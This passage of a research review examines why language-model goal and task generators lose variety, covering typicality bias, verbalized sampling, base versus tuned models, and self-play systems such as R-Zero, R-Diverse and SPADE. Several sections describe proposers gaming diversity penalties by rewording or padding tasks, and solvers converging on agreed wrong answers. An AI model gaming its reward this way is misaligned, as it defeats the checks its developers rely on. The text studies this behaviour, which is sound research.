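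This is clear evidence of a correlation, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organisation. If more probable answers also tend to be better written, part of the estimated bias is a preference for quality. In a second test, on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. This test has the same problem to a greater degree, because it did not match the answers on correctness. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets, so the preference for typical text may not be limited to humans.

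The size of the effect is also uncertain. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the estimates of $\alpha$ come from the average log-probability per token. Taken literally, these estimates imply an exponent of $1+\alpha/(n\beta)$ for an answer of $n$ tokens. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and an illustrative $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 1.57 for a ten-token goal and 1.03 for a 200-token story. These figures are rough because developers choose different penalties and reward scales, but they suggest that the measured bias could noticeably sharpen the distribution of short goals while being too weak to explain a large loss of variety in stories.

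A decisive experiment would train one model on the original ratings and another on ratings corrected for typicality. *Verbalized Sampling* leaves correcting reward models to future work.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The remedy that *Verbalized Sampling* is named after needs no retraining. The prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. A completely collapsed model gives the most likely reply to any prompt, so a request for one joke always gets the most likely joke. The most likely reply to a request for a set with probabilities is a whole set, which may resemble the range of jokes in the pretraining data. The accompanying proof shows that such a reply can reproduce the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities are accurate, but it can't show that they will be.

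In tests on up to ten models, this made diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as under ordinary prompting. The scores below are mean pairwise embedding distances multiplied by 100.

| Type of text | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Much of the gain came from asking for a list. A plain list without probabilities provided 89% of the gain for jokes and 59% for stories. Human raters agreed about the jokes, scoring their diversity on a four-point scale at 1.83 without a list, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with a list that included probabilities. But for stories the corresponding scores were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so almost all of the improvement they noticed came with the probabilities.

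Other groups have had mixed results with verbalized sampling. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried it on two small open models. On a story-writing benchmark, diversity rose from 30.2 to 42.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, and quality scores also rose. They did not compare it with asking for a plain list, which is the most important comparison for judging whether the probabilities matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) made that comparison on questions with many valid answers and concluded that verbalized sampling performs about the same or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, coverage was 92.8% for a plain list and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. With the original wording of verbalized sampling, coverage was about one point higher than for the plain list.

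One application in *Verbalized Sampling* comes close to goal generation. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems under each style of prompt, another model solved them, and a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 40.7% on three mathematics tests before this training. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered its score to 34.5%, while problems from plain lists raised it to 42.1% and those from lists with probabilities to 45.5%. The style of request evidently affected how useful the problems were for training, although the better sets may also have contained harder or clearer problems.

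The method aims to recover the pretraining distribution, which is a drawback for an open-ended system. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to name US states, the probabilities it gave matched the states' frequencies in a large web corpus much more closely than the answers from ordinary prompts did. A goal generator prompted this way might repeat itself less but still propose only goals that many people have written down. Asking only for answers below some probability threshold might help. Lowering the threshold increased diversity with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but nobody appears to have tried this with goals.

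Verbalized sampling also has no memory from one request to the next, as Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) point out in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. A model could return the same five goals every time. Even so, the method worked well in their experiments, in which 20 models wrote stories with blanks for the characters' names and then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. This alone cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average. A list of forbidden names worked much less well, because the models began to overuse other names.

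### Comparisons of base models with their assistants

Verbalized sampling can recover diversity only if the base model has it. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) measured this diversity in two model families, Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). They had each base model and its official instruction-tuned version write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model then labeled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as location, genre and main character's name. The diversity score was the entropy of these labels, averaged over the attributes.

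In both families, the tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models. The gap widened with size, because larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Having the tuned model brainstorm first, or write several deliberately different stories in one conversation, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the tuned Llama models wrote several stories in one conversation, their stories' diversity stayed roughly constant as the models grew, instead of falling.

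A developer's instruction-tuned model can differ from its base model in many ways, so Springer and colleagues also trained their own models. They pretrained models of three sizes and then applied supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers.

| Parameters | Base model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
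| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

If these entropies are in bits, the largest model's entropy fell from the equivalent of about 377 equally common labels per attribute to about 118. The drop was largest in the middle-sized model, so the trend with size is less clear than in the published families.

Supervised fine-tuning involves no preference ratings, so biased raters can't have caused these drops. Springer and colleagues attribute them to the example answers, which cover a narrower range of subjects than the pretraining data. The more closely a model fitted the examples, the less diverse its stories were, and adding more examples reduced diversity further. They also fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on more topics wrote stories about a wider range of topics. Because the researchers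 varied the data themselves, this test is the strongest evidence here that post-training data can cause narrowing.

Their remedy separates what a text is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, short tags such as "location: Baghdad" precede each passage, so the model learns to produce varied tags. During fine-tuning, tags still precede each answer, but the model is not trained to predict them, which largely preserves the variety it learned earlier. To write a story, it first generates tags and then a text to match. In the largest model, this closed about 85% of the gap with the base model and left average scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests almost unchanged (62.3% against 62.4%). The full method requires the developer to annotate the pretraining data, so nobody can apply it to a finished assistant.

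Preference training can still add to the loss. *Verbalized Sampling* measured diversity in Tulu 3 checkpoints released after each stage of post-training. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell in both the fine-tuning and preference stages, from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 15%. The tuned model could therefore still produce much of the lost variety, though it no longer did so with ordinary prompts.

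The same training methods can remove different amounts of diversity when the training data differ. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tested 13 models from the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released the weights and data, on 15 tasks. Two lines of models went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on different data, and they lost different amounts of diversity. The study also traced the loss to the models' weights rather than to the format in which they write out their reasoning.

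### The keeper of the lighthouse

If narrow data can cause narrow output, researchers should be able to find the source of a particular cliché. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models by four different developers, using prompts no more specific than "Write a story." At least one of just eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The same words recurred across models as well as within them, with "lighthouse" appearing in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

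The clichés did not come from ordinary fiction. "Elias" made up 2,428 of every million words in the models' stories, but 2.7 in a collection of contemporary novels and 4.0 in the fiction from Olmo 3's pretraining data. It was more common in the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, at 52.7 per million, but still 46 times rarer than in the generated stories. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contained at least one of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

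Post-training data is therefore probably the source, but its frequencies alone cannot explain why the words took over. Sharpening could account for part of the difference. Suppose one type of story makes up 4% of a model's output and 96 other types make up 1% each. Sharpening with an exponent of 2 would raise the common type's share to 14%, and an exponent of 4 would raise it to 73%. A rare pattern can therefore become dominant if each alternative is even rarer.

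This explanation only works if the pattern was already more likely than its alternatives when the sharpening began. Nothing in the pretraining frequencies suggests that it was, which weakens the case for the simplest version of typicality bias, where tuning amplifies whatever the base model already produces most often. Perhaps supervised fine-tuning introduced the pattern and later stages amplified it. Hamilton and Mimno suggest another possibility, that alignment steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other post-training stories and leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice. They did not test this, sample base models, or retrain a model without the 3,053 stories, so they have shown only a correlation between those stories and the models' output.

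### Models that are too varied

Studies that compare a tuned model with its base model treat any loss of variety as a fault, but a base model's variety isn't necessarily the right amount. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with the people they are supposed to imitate. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If $p$ gives the probabilities of the human answers and $q$ those of the model's answers, the collision ratio is

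$$R = \frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied (over-dispersed). Each sum is the reciprocal of the effective number at order 2. If people proposed the three kitchen goals with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a model with the squared and rescaled probabilities would have a ratio of 1.32. A model that proposed all three equally often would have a ratio of 0.88.

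Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, a standard measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit the human ones. A model that fits the human answers very well therefore has roughly human diversity. A model that fits them imperfectly can be more or less diverse than humans.

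The researchers tested this by fine-tuning four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers varied too little. With enough training data, all four moved close to 1. For human solutions to programming problems, which they compared by code structure, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved the models towards 1 from both sides.

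These results agree with those of Springer and colleagues more than the titles suggest. In both studies, supervised fine-tuning moved a model towards the diversity of its training data, and it narrowed the output when that data was less diverse than the model's earlier output. *PRISM* is consistent with this, since it increased the diversity of stories by training on several deliberately different answers to each prompt. But the argument doesn't extend to preference training, where a rater's bias can persist however much data a developer collects, as Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge.

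For goals, the difficulty is choosing the target. A generator fine-tuned on goals that people invented for a kitchen could propose goals as varied as theirs. This would help with repetition and convergence, but the generator's goals would probably also be about as familiar as the human ones.

### From stories to goals

No published study appears to compare a base model with its tuned version as goal generators for the same agent. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with models that write exercises for another model to learn from. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B were given the same three examples, and each wrote 1,000 school mathematics problems. The base model's problems were more varied, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.313 against 0.421 for the tuned model's. The base model was also sampled at a lower temperature, 0.7 against 1.0, which should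 have made its problems less varied.

The result reversed for coding questions, where the similarity was 0.468 for the base model and 0.389 for the tuned one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the base model copying phrases from the examples. A base model used to generate goals could do the same, because its prompt usually contains example goals or a list of past ones.

Base models also wrote lower-quality text in most of the tests, so Zhu and colleagues had the base model draft each problem and the tuned model correct it. A small model scored 17.8% on a mathematics test after training on the tuned model's problems, 22.5% after training on the base model's, and 29.8% after training on the corrected drafts. The same method might work in a kitchen, with a base model proposing goals and an assistant repairing or rejecting those that make no sense. But kitchen goals, unlike self-contained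 mathematics problems, have to suit the objects in the room and the agent's current skills.

*Go-Browse* (2025) compared two models as proposers of tasks for an agent that uses websites. GPT-4o proposed 243 tasks that change something on a site, which fell into 34 clusters, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed 516, which fell into 19. Post-training in general can't explain the difference, because both models had it, though differences in their data or methods might.

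The effect of having many acceptable answers probably carries over from stories to goals. A prompt for a new goal, like a prompt for a story, has no single correct reply, so small preferences can decide which replies dominate. The size of the effect may differ, because the generator's prompt changes with the room and the list of past goals, while "Write a story" stays the same. These experiments also used models that had finished training, and a proposer that keeps learning during a run can lose variety in other ways.

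The frequency of tasks in the pretraining data remains a serious alternative explanation for the narrowing. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that task proposers tend to propose clean, familiar tasks that match their pretraining data, and Nachkov and colleagues gave a similar reason for their agent's calculators and prime checkers. Even the typicality formula requires a base model that already proposes some goals more often than others. If 90% of the goals a base model proposes in a kitchen are recipes, undoing post-training will not produce many other goals.

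Prompts may also cause the narrowing, as they may have in LMA3's kitchen environment. In *BARE*, when the base model copied the examples in its prompt, its output became less varied than the tuned model's, so a prompt can narrow the output of a model that has had no post-training.

Low temperature may matter even more in some systems. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$, so a low temperature sharpens a distribution in the same way as typicality bias. If each of the three kitchen goals were a single token, Voyager's temperature of 0.1 would raise their probabilities to the tenth power and give "fry a potato" a 99.4% share, compared with 66% for an exponent of 2. A system run at such a temperature would look collapsed whether or not post-training had narrowed the model.

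Researchers could use the Olmo 3 checkpoints to separate these causes. They could have the model from each stage propose thousands of goals for one kitchen, with the same short prompt and a temperature of 1, and discard the impossible goals so that nonsense does not count as variety. They could then plot the logarithm of each goal's frequency after tuning against the logarithm of its frequency before. If typicality bias is the main cause, equally good goals should lie near a straight line with a slope of $\gamma$, which is greater than 1. If the post-training data over-represented certain goals, as it may have done with the lighthouse, those goals would lie far above the line. If the base model's goals were already almost all recipes, the narrowing would come mostly from pretraining, the prompt or the kitchen.

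## Experiments with goal proposers trained alongside the learner

In self-play training, a proposer learns to invent tasks while a solver learns to solve them. The two can be separate models or one model with two prompts. Training rewards the proposer for tasks that suit the solver, and each update makes the kinds of task that earned the most reward more likely. The proposer's tasks can therefore become less varied during a run even if its prompt never changes.

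Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, short programs or text games, so they provide only indirect evidence about goals for an agent in a particular place. But researchers can use them to change what the proposer learns from and see how the tasks it proposes change.

### Why medium difficulty can favour one kind of task

A proposer that earned reward whenever the solver failed could propose impossible tasks, and one that earned reward whenever the solver succeeded could propose trivial ones. Many systems therefore pay most for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time. R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this without knowing the right answers. It starts from two copies of one base model. The solver answers each question several times, and $s$ is the share of its attempts that give the most common answer. The proposer's reward for the question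 is

$$R = \min(s,\ 1-s).$$

If five of ten attempts agree, the reward is 0.5, the maximum. It is 0.1 if nine agree and 0.3 if only three do. The formula measures agreement, not correctness, so a question that splits the solver evenly between two wrong answers also earns the maximum. The proposer trains while the solver stays frozen, then the solver trains on the proposer's new questions, using its own most common answer to each as the label.

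This reward is calculated for each question separately, so a question gets the same reward whether it is the first of its kind or the thousandth. If one kind of question gets slightly more reward than the others, training shifts towards it. R-Zero's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can magnify small differences. It compares several outputs for the same prompt by subtracting their mean reward from each reward and, in its usual form, dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose one of four proposed questions gets a reward of 0.50 and the other three get 0.40. The adjusted rewards are 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. They would be the same if the first question's reward were 0.41.

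As the solver gets better at the favoured kind of task, the proposer's reward falls, which in principle should push it towards other kinds. But the proposer may be able to make the same kind of task harder instead. Suppose the agent in the kitchen completes each step of a recipe with probability 0.9, so that it completes a seven-step recipe 48% of the time. When it improves to 0.95 per step, a 14-step recipe is about as hard (49%), and at 0.99 per step, a 69-step recipe is (50%). The proposer could keep its reward near the maximum throughout just by proposing longer recipes.

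Tasks that no agent can learn may also keep earning reward. If the agent has to guess which of two closed cupboards contains the parsley, and the parsley moves at random, its success rate will stay at 50%.

### A penalty that improved while repetition rose

R-Zero subtracts a penalty for repetition from each question's reward. It compares the questions in a training batch by BLEU, a score for how many words and short phrases two texts share, and groups similar ones into clusters. A question's penalty is its cluster's share of the batch. If 25 of 100 questions form one cluster, each has a penalty of 0.25, which at a weight of 1 would halve the maximum reward.

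The proposer can avoid R-Zero's repetition penalty by rewording a question or by repeating it in a later batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both. As R-Zero trained, the penalty fell, so by that measure the questions were becoming more varied. But they became more similar to questions from earlier rounds, and questions within the same round required increasingly similar skills.

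Their examples of hidden repetition include three versions of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, which differ only in phrases such as "find the number of ways" and "how many ways". Other questions keep the structure but change the numbers, such as asking for three consecutive integers divisible by 3, 4 and 5, or by 5, 7 and 11. A third type changes the story, turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about vehicles and wheels.

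GPT-4o also compared each new R-Zero question with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it labelled duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. These levels are probably too high, because GPT-4o was told to count any two problems that use the same technique as duplicates and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. Some of the rise would also have occurred without any narrowing, since even an unchanging generator produces more duplicates as the list of earlier questions grows. The rise in similarity within rounds is better evidence of narrowing, because that similarity is averaged over pairs from the same round and so isn't affected by the number of earlier questions.

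Reward can mislead in the same way. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracked a proposer and solver over nine rounds of coding tasks. Rewards rose gradually, but the measured complexity of the generated tasks was unstable. Sometimes reward shifted between the proposer and the solver without a corresponding change in the tasks.

### Memory and similarity between solutions

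R-Diverse makes two changes to R-Zero's penalty. It remembers questions from all earlier rounds, and it compares them by how one would solve them.

To compare questions, the system has a coding model translate each one into a short Python function. The prompt requires the model to move the numbers into the function's arguments and to replace names such as "apple" or "speed" with letters. A second model turns the code into an embedding. The chickens-and-rabbits puzzle becomes two equations in $x$ and $y$, and the one about vehicles becomes nearly the same code. The code does not have to be correct, because it is used only for this comparison. In the kitchen, "fry a potato" and "roast an apple" might both become "take an object, heat it", while "hide the knife in the fridge" would give a different program.

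The memory stores the embeddings of earlier questions that were neither too easy nor too hard. For a new question, the system finds the highest cosine similarity to any stored question, $P_{\max}$, and the mean similarity to all of them, $P_{\text{mean}}$. The penalty counts only the amounts above two thresholds:

$$P = 0.5\,[P_{\max}-0.5]_+ + 0.5\,[P_{\text{mean}}-0.25]_+ ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero. The first term discourages near-copies of a single old question. The second discourages questions that resemble the collection as a whole, even if no single predecessor is very close.

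If a question's highest similarity is 0.8 and its mean similarity is 0.35, then

$$P = 0.5\times 0.30 + 0.5\times 0.10 = 0.20.$$

The penalty has a weight of 1, so a question of ideal difficulty would earn a reward of 0.30 instead of 0.50, before any penalty for repetition within the round. An exact copy of an old question with the same mean similarity would have a penalty of 0.30 and could still earn 0.20. R-Diverse reduces the reward for repetition but still allows it, unlike a filter that rejects similar goals outright.

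With these changes, the share of questions that GPT-4o labeled as duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, even though the memory was growing. This is a good sign, but the check was not fully independent of the embeddings. GPT-4o compared each new question with only the three old questions closest to it by embedding similarity, so if the proposer had learned to write duplicates with dissimilar embeddings, GPT-4o could have missed them too.

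The solver also did better with R-Diverse than with R-Zero. With a four-billion-parameter model, the average score on seven mathematics tests was 42.58 before training. With R-Zero, it peaked at 49.07 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to where it started. With R-Diverse, it was 50.68 after three rounds and 52.59 after five, so the lead over R-Zero grew from 1.6 points to nearly ten. The main benefit was therefore that training continued to help for longer. With an eight-billion-parameter model, R-Zero declined less, to 53.1 after five rounds, against 56.46 for R-Diverse.

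Removing the two similarity terms from the memory penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 2.71 points, and removing the code-based comparison lowered it by 2.09. These differences are not much larger than the fluctuations in test scores. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the same model scored 2.19 after two rounds and 16.04 after four, a difference large enough to move the average of the seven tests by about two points.

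*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, ICML 2026) also uses a history of earlier problems, but measures similarity using the solver's internal representations. It trains a "one-class" detector, meaning one that learns only from problems the solver has already practised. The proposer loses reward when the detector classifies a new problem as familiar. "New" therefore means new to the solver, not necessarily to an outside reader. According to *OCNR*, this prevented the usual decline on mathematics and coding tests and let models improve over many more rounds.

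### When the diversity reward becomes the target

All these penalties are part of the reward, so training also teaches the proposer to get around them. R-Zero's proposer could change the wording. R-Diverse blocks this, but a proposer could still add pointless steps to a problem until the code looked different. "Fry a potato, then open and close the fridge twice" requires a longer program than "fry a potato" but teaches the agent little more. R-Diverse's experiments probably would not have exposed much of this, because the proposer trained for only five steps in each of five rounds.

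*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a blog post by Hamish Ivison, *Diversity as the bottleneck in self-play* (May 2026). A proposer without outside material collapsed onto a handful of nearly identical programs. Explicit rewards for diversity worked only until the proposer learned to exploit them. Conditioning the proposer on an external collection of documents kept working the longest.

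Corpus grounding gives the proposer a newly sampled outside document each time it proposes a goal. The method doesn't reward diversity, so the proposer has no diversity score to exploit, but it could still learn to ignore the documents.

### One maze, 41 times

In SPADE, one language model both designs text-based environments and learns to act in them. For each environment, it writes a hint and a Python program that contains the rules and the test of success. It then plays the environment with and without the hint. The main experiments trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters for 400 steps.

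Part of the designer's reward is based on how much the hint raises the agent's average score. If the agent averages 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, the increase is 0.35. A game of pure chance would get no reward from this part, because a hint about strategy could not help. But this part has a weight of 0.4, while the other part has a weight of 0.6 and rewards environments that the agent wins about 40% to 60% of the time, so SPADE keeps much of the incentive for medium difficulty.

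For each new environment, the designer reads a document from a collection of 10,000 mathematical and 5,000 scientific texts, though some are off-topic web pages. One early environment was a game about a family dispute over a car, based on a post by someone who co-owned the car with a grandfather. A late one was a simulated laboratory, based on a textbook problem about heating a gas. The designer also has a memory of up to 200 past environments, and it receives some of those where the hint helped most as starting points for variations.

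Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the documents. Between steps 290 and 312, it produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, changing only the layout and minor rules. Over the same steps, the full system produced tasks on subjects including probability, quantum computing, volcanoes, blood disorders and radar. The Vendi score (the effective number of distinct environments) divided by the total number of environments was 0.68 with documents and 0.04 without. Comparing the texts by word frequencies instead gave 0.53 and 0.05.

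The version without documents already proposed a narrow range of tasks at the start. In samples of 24 environments, its Vendi score was about 1.6 early in training, rose to about 5.2 near step 100, and then fell back to about 2. The low starting score suggests that the model, prompt and sampling settings caused much of the narrowness, as they can in a fixed generator.

Two features of the system may have encouraged mazes in particular. The prompt for multi-turn games lists exploring a grid first among its examples of good games. The memory gives the designer successful environments to vary, so after a maze scored well, the designer would see it again and might write another. R-Diverse, by contrast, uses its memory to discourage similar questions. Liu and colleagues did not report a run with neither documents nor memory, which would help to show whether the memory made the collapse worse.

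### Varied tasks that made the model worse

The documents preserved variety in every version that used them during live training, but this did not guarantee that the agent learned. The test scores below are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, taken at each run's best checkpoint. The untrained model scored 50.2.

| Version | Documents | Designer trained | Memory | Diversity per environment | Test average |
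|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPADE | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.68 | 58.3 |
| No memory | Yes | Yes | No | 0.69 | 53.2 |
| No documents | No | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 53.5 |
| No designer training or memory | Yes | No | No | 0.70 | 40.5 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | No | – | 53.0 |

Varied tasks were not enough to improve the model. The version with no designer training or memory had the most varied tasks, but it scored almost ten points below the untrained model. Even the version that collapsed into mazes scored 13 points higher than it did.

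This control differs from full SPADE in two ways, so comparing them can't separate the effect of designer training from the effect of memory. The control differs from the no-memory version only in whether the designer was trained. Those two versions had almost identical diversity, but the no-memory version scored 53.2 and the control scored 40.5. Without a memory, designer training seems to have added nearly 13 points, presumably because it made the tasks suit the agent better. The table has only one run per version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

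The version with the GPT-5.5 pool changes even more at once. Its designer was stronger, had no memory, and wrote all the environments in advance. The version's score of 53.0 therefore doesn't isolate how much SPADE gained from adapting the tasks during training.

Liu and colleagues also mention a fixed pool with a diversity of only 0.12, which they excluded from their main comparison because its environments were generated differently. They don't identify the pool, but it may well be the GPT-5.5 one. If it is, documents do not always produce varied tasks, because that designer had them too, and a narrow pool trained the agent about as well as the no-memory version, whose diversity was 0.69. The low score could have another cause, such as repeated samples of the same environments from the pool. The figure is therefore too ambiguous to support a conclusion about documents.

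The version without documents had its best checkpoint at step 111, close to its peak in diversity, and its test results stopped improving once its tasks narrowed again. The loss of diversity may have stopped the learning, but the no-memory version also had its best result at step 111 even though its tasks stayed diverse throughout, so something else may have limited both.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that variety helps when the tasks also suit the learner. SPADE normally rotates through six kinds of skill, such as logical deduction and spatial reasoning. When Liu and colleagues restricted it to two and kept everything else the same, the test average fell from 58.3 to 53.7, which reduced the gain over the untrained model from 8.1 points to 3.5. Some of the loss may reflect less practice on skills that the tests measure directly, but gains on science and coding tests were smaller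 too.

### The invisible leash

Liu and colleagues explain the maze run with the "invisible leash" argument that a generator working only from its own output drifts towards patterns it already tends to produce. Outside documents let it move further from those patterns.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, use the same phrase for a different claim, taken from earlier work on reinforcement learning. This training can reward only outputs that the model produces, so a solution with zero probability under the base model never earns a reward and its probability stays at zero. Self-play can make solutions that the base model can already produce more likely, but it can't add new ones.

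Language models give almost every string some probability, but rare outputs are unlikely to appear in a limited number of attempts. The full SPADE run produced 3,310 environments. A type of task with a constant one-in-a-million probability per proposal would have had about a 0.3% chance of appearing at least once in that many attempts.

Chae and colleagues tested their version on the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system in which one model writes and solves coding tasks. They measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeded. The trained models did better than the base models when $k$ was small and worse when it was large, although the difference at large $k$ was not statistically significant. This pattern is what one would expect if training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

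This limit restricts which outputs a proposer can produce, but collapse is a matter of how it divides its proposals among them. A proposer confined to its base model's range could still spread its tasks evenly across many types, so the argument from zero probabilities does not explain why SPADE kept producing mazes. There must be another cause, such as a reward that favoured mazes or a memory that kept leading it back to them.

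Documents help because they change the prompt. A mathematics page and a page about car ownership lead to different distributions of tasks, and the mixture over thousands of pages is much broader than the output from one fixed prompt. But the designer's weights are the same whichever page it is given, and it still can't write anything beyond its abilities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

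A broad mixture is also not enough for open-endedness. SPADE's range of subjects hardly changed during training. All 13 subject areas were present from the first step, and after Liu and colleagues removed repeated use of the same documents, a simple classifier could barely distinguish early environments from late ones. In subject matter, the environments resembled independent draws from a broad but constant distribution, which can't satisfy Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition. Other features did change. For instance, the share of physics environments that gave away the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%, which made the tasks harder.

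The documents are also mostly human-written, so they do little to prevent familiar goals. And the method may be harder to use in an existing environment, where goals have to suit the objects already there. For example, a page about stage magic might lead to "make the apple disappear under a bowl" only if the kitchen has a bowl.

### When self-play fails for other reasons

Not every study finds that the proposer narrows first. Chae and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token, in experiments with the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Overall entropy fell during training, but it stayed higher for the proposer than for the solver. When they stopped training the proposer, their smaller model's entropy fell less, which fits the idea that training both roles speeds up the narrowing.

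Token entropy is a poor measure of task variety, though. A proposer that chose variable names at random but always wrote the same kind of program could have high entropy. The two roles also produce different kinds of text, and a solver that can work out the answer should have low entropy. The result counts against the idea that the proposer becomes predictable first, but it doesn't show that the tasks stayed varied.

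Chae and colleagues also changed the proposer's reward so that it peaked when the solver succeeded half the time, much as R-Zero's reward peaks when half the solver's answers agree. This lowered accuracy by 2% and had little effect on entropy, so rewarding medium difficulty did not noticeably speed up the loss of entropy in this system. It may still have changed which tasks the proposer favoured.

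In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trace failures in self-play to a different cause, invalid tasks entering the training pool. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and predict their output. In the stable version, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They tested several reward combinations with and without this check.

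With the check, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under every reward tested. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward, even when the solver's answers were graded against the true output. The pool had filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of formatting. When the reward depended on agreement among the solver's own answers, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

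Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every accepted program has exactly one output. Without the check, training again made the solver worse when it was rewarded for agreeing with itself, but left it near its starting accuracy when the reward depended on the true output. The check is therefore less important where the environment already rules out ambiguous tasks.

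This is a collapse in accuracy, and Pu and colleagues did not measure the variety of the tasks. Their result still offers another explanation for R-Zero's decline. R-Zero's solver also learns from its own most common answers, which no program checks, so wrong labels may have built up over the rounds. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since R-Diverse uses the same kind of labels and kept improving for five rounds. But repetition and wrong labels could reinforce each other if the proposer keeps returning to a type of question that the solver consistently gets wrong.

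The check did not sustain learning indefinitely either. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440, and then stagnated. By the late stage, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's limited ability to produce new problems, but also point to the narrow range of difficulty that suits the solver. Loosening the check admitted bad tasks without restoring progress. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding tasks from outside, which is similar to SPADE's use of documents.

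## Tests of archives and judges of interestingness

A generator with fixed weights can't learn to stop repeating goals, so designers have to rely on external components to prevent repetition. The usual method combines an archive of earlier goals with a judge of interestingness, a language model that decides whether a proposed goal is worthwhile and new compared with those in the archive. The best-known tests of this method are OMNI and its successor, OMNI-EPIC.

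### A judge added to learning progress

Zhang and colleagues designed OMNI to fix a weakness in learning progress, a popular rule for choosing an agent's next task. The rule favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. OMNI keeps two running averages of that rate, $p_{\text{recent}}$, which reacts quickly, and $p_{\text{gradual}}$, which lags behind, and measures progress as

$$LP = |f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})|,$$

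where $f$ magnifies changes at low success rates. Progress is zero on tasks the agent has mastered and on tasks it always fails, so training concentrates on those in between.

The weakness is that slight variants of a learnable task also show progress. An agent improving at slicing one potato also improves at slicing two, three or four, and the rule counts each as a separate opportunity.

OMNI therefore shows a language model the tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others are interesting. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001:

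$$p_i = \frac{m_i\,LP_i}{\sum_j m_j\,LP_j}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if interesting}\\ 0.001 & \text{if boring.}\end{cases}$$

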